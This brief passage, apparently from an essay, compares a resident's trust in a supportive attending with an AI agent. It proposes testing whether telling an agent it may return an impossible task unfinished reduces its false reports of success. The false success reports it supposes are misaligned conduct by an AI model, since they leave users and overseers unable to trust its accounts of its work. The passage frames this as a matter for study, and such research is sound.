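An attending's support can make a resident safer to trust, and the same might be true of an agent. Researchers could test this part of the dispute by giving an agent the same impossible task many times, sometimes adding that it is fine to come back with the job unfinished, and comparing how often it falsely reports success with and without that reassurance. If the reassurance reduces false reports, users should include it, though it still wouldn't amount to much of a relationship. A resident remembers in March that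 her attending was decent about a failed procedure in September, while an agent without a stored memory needs the reassurance every time.
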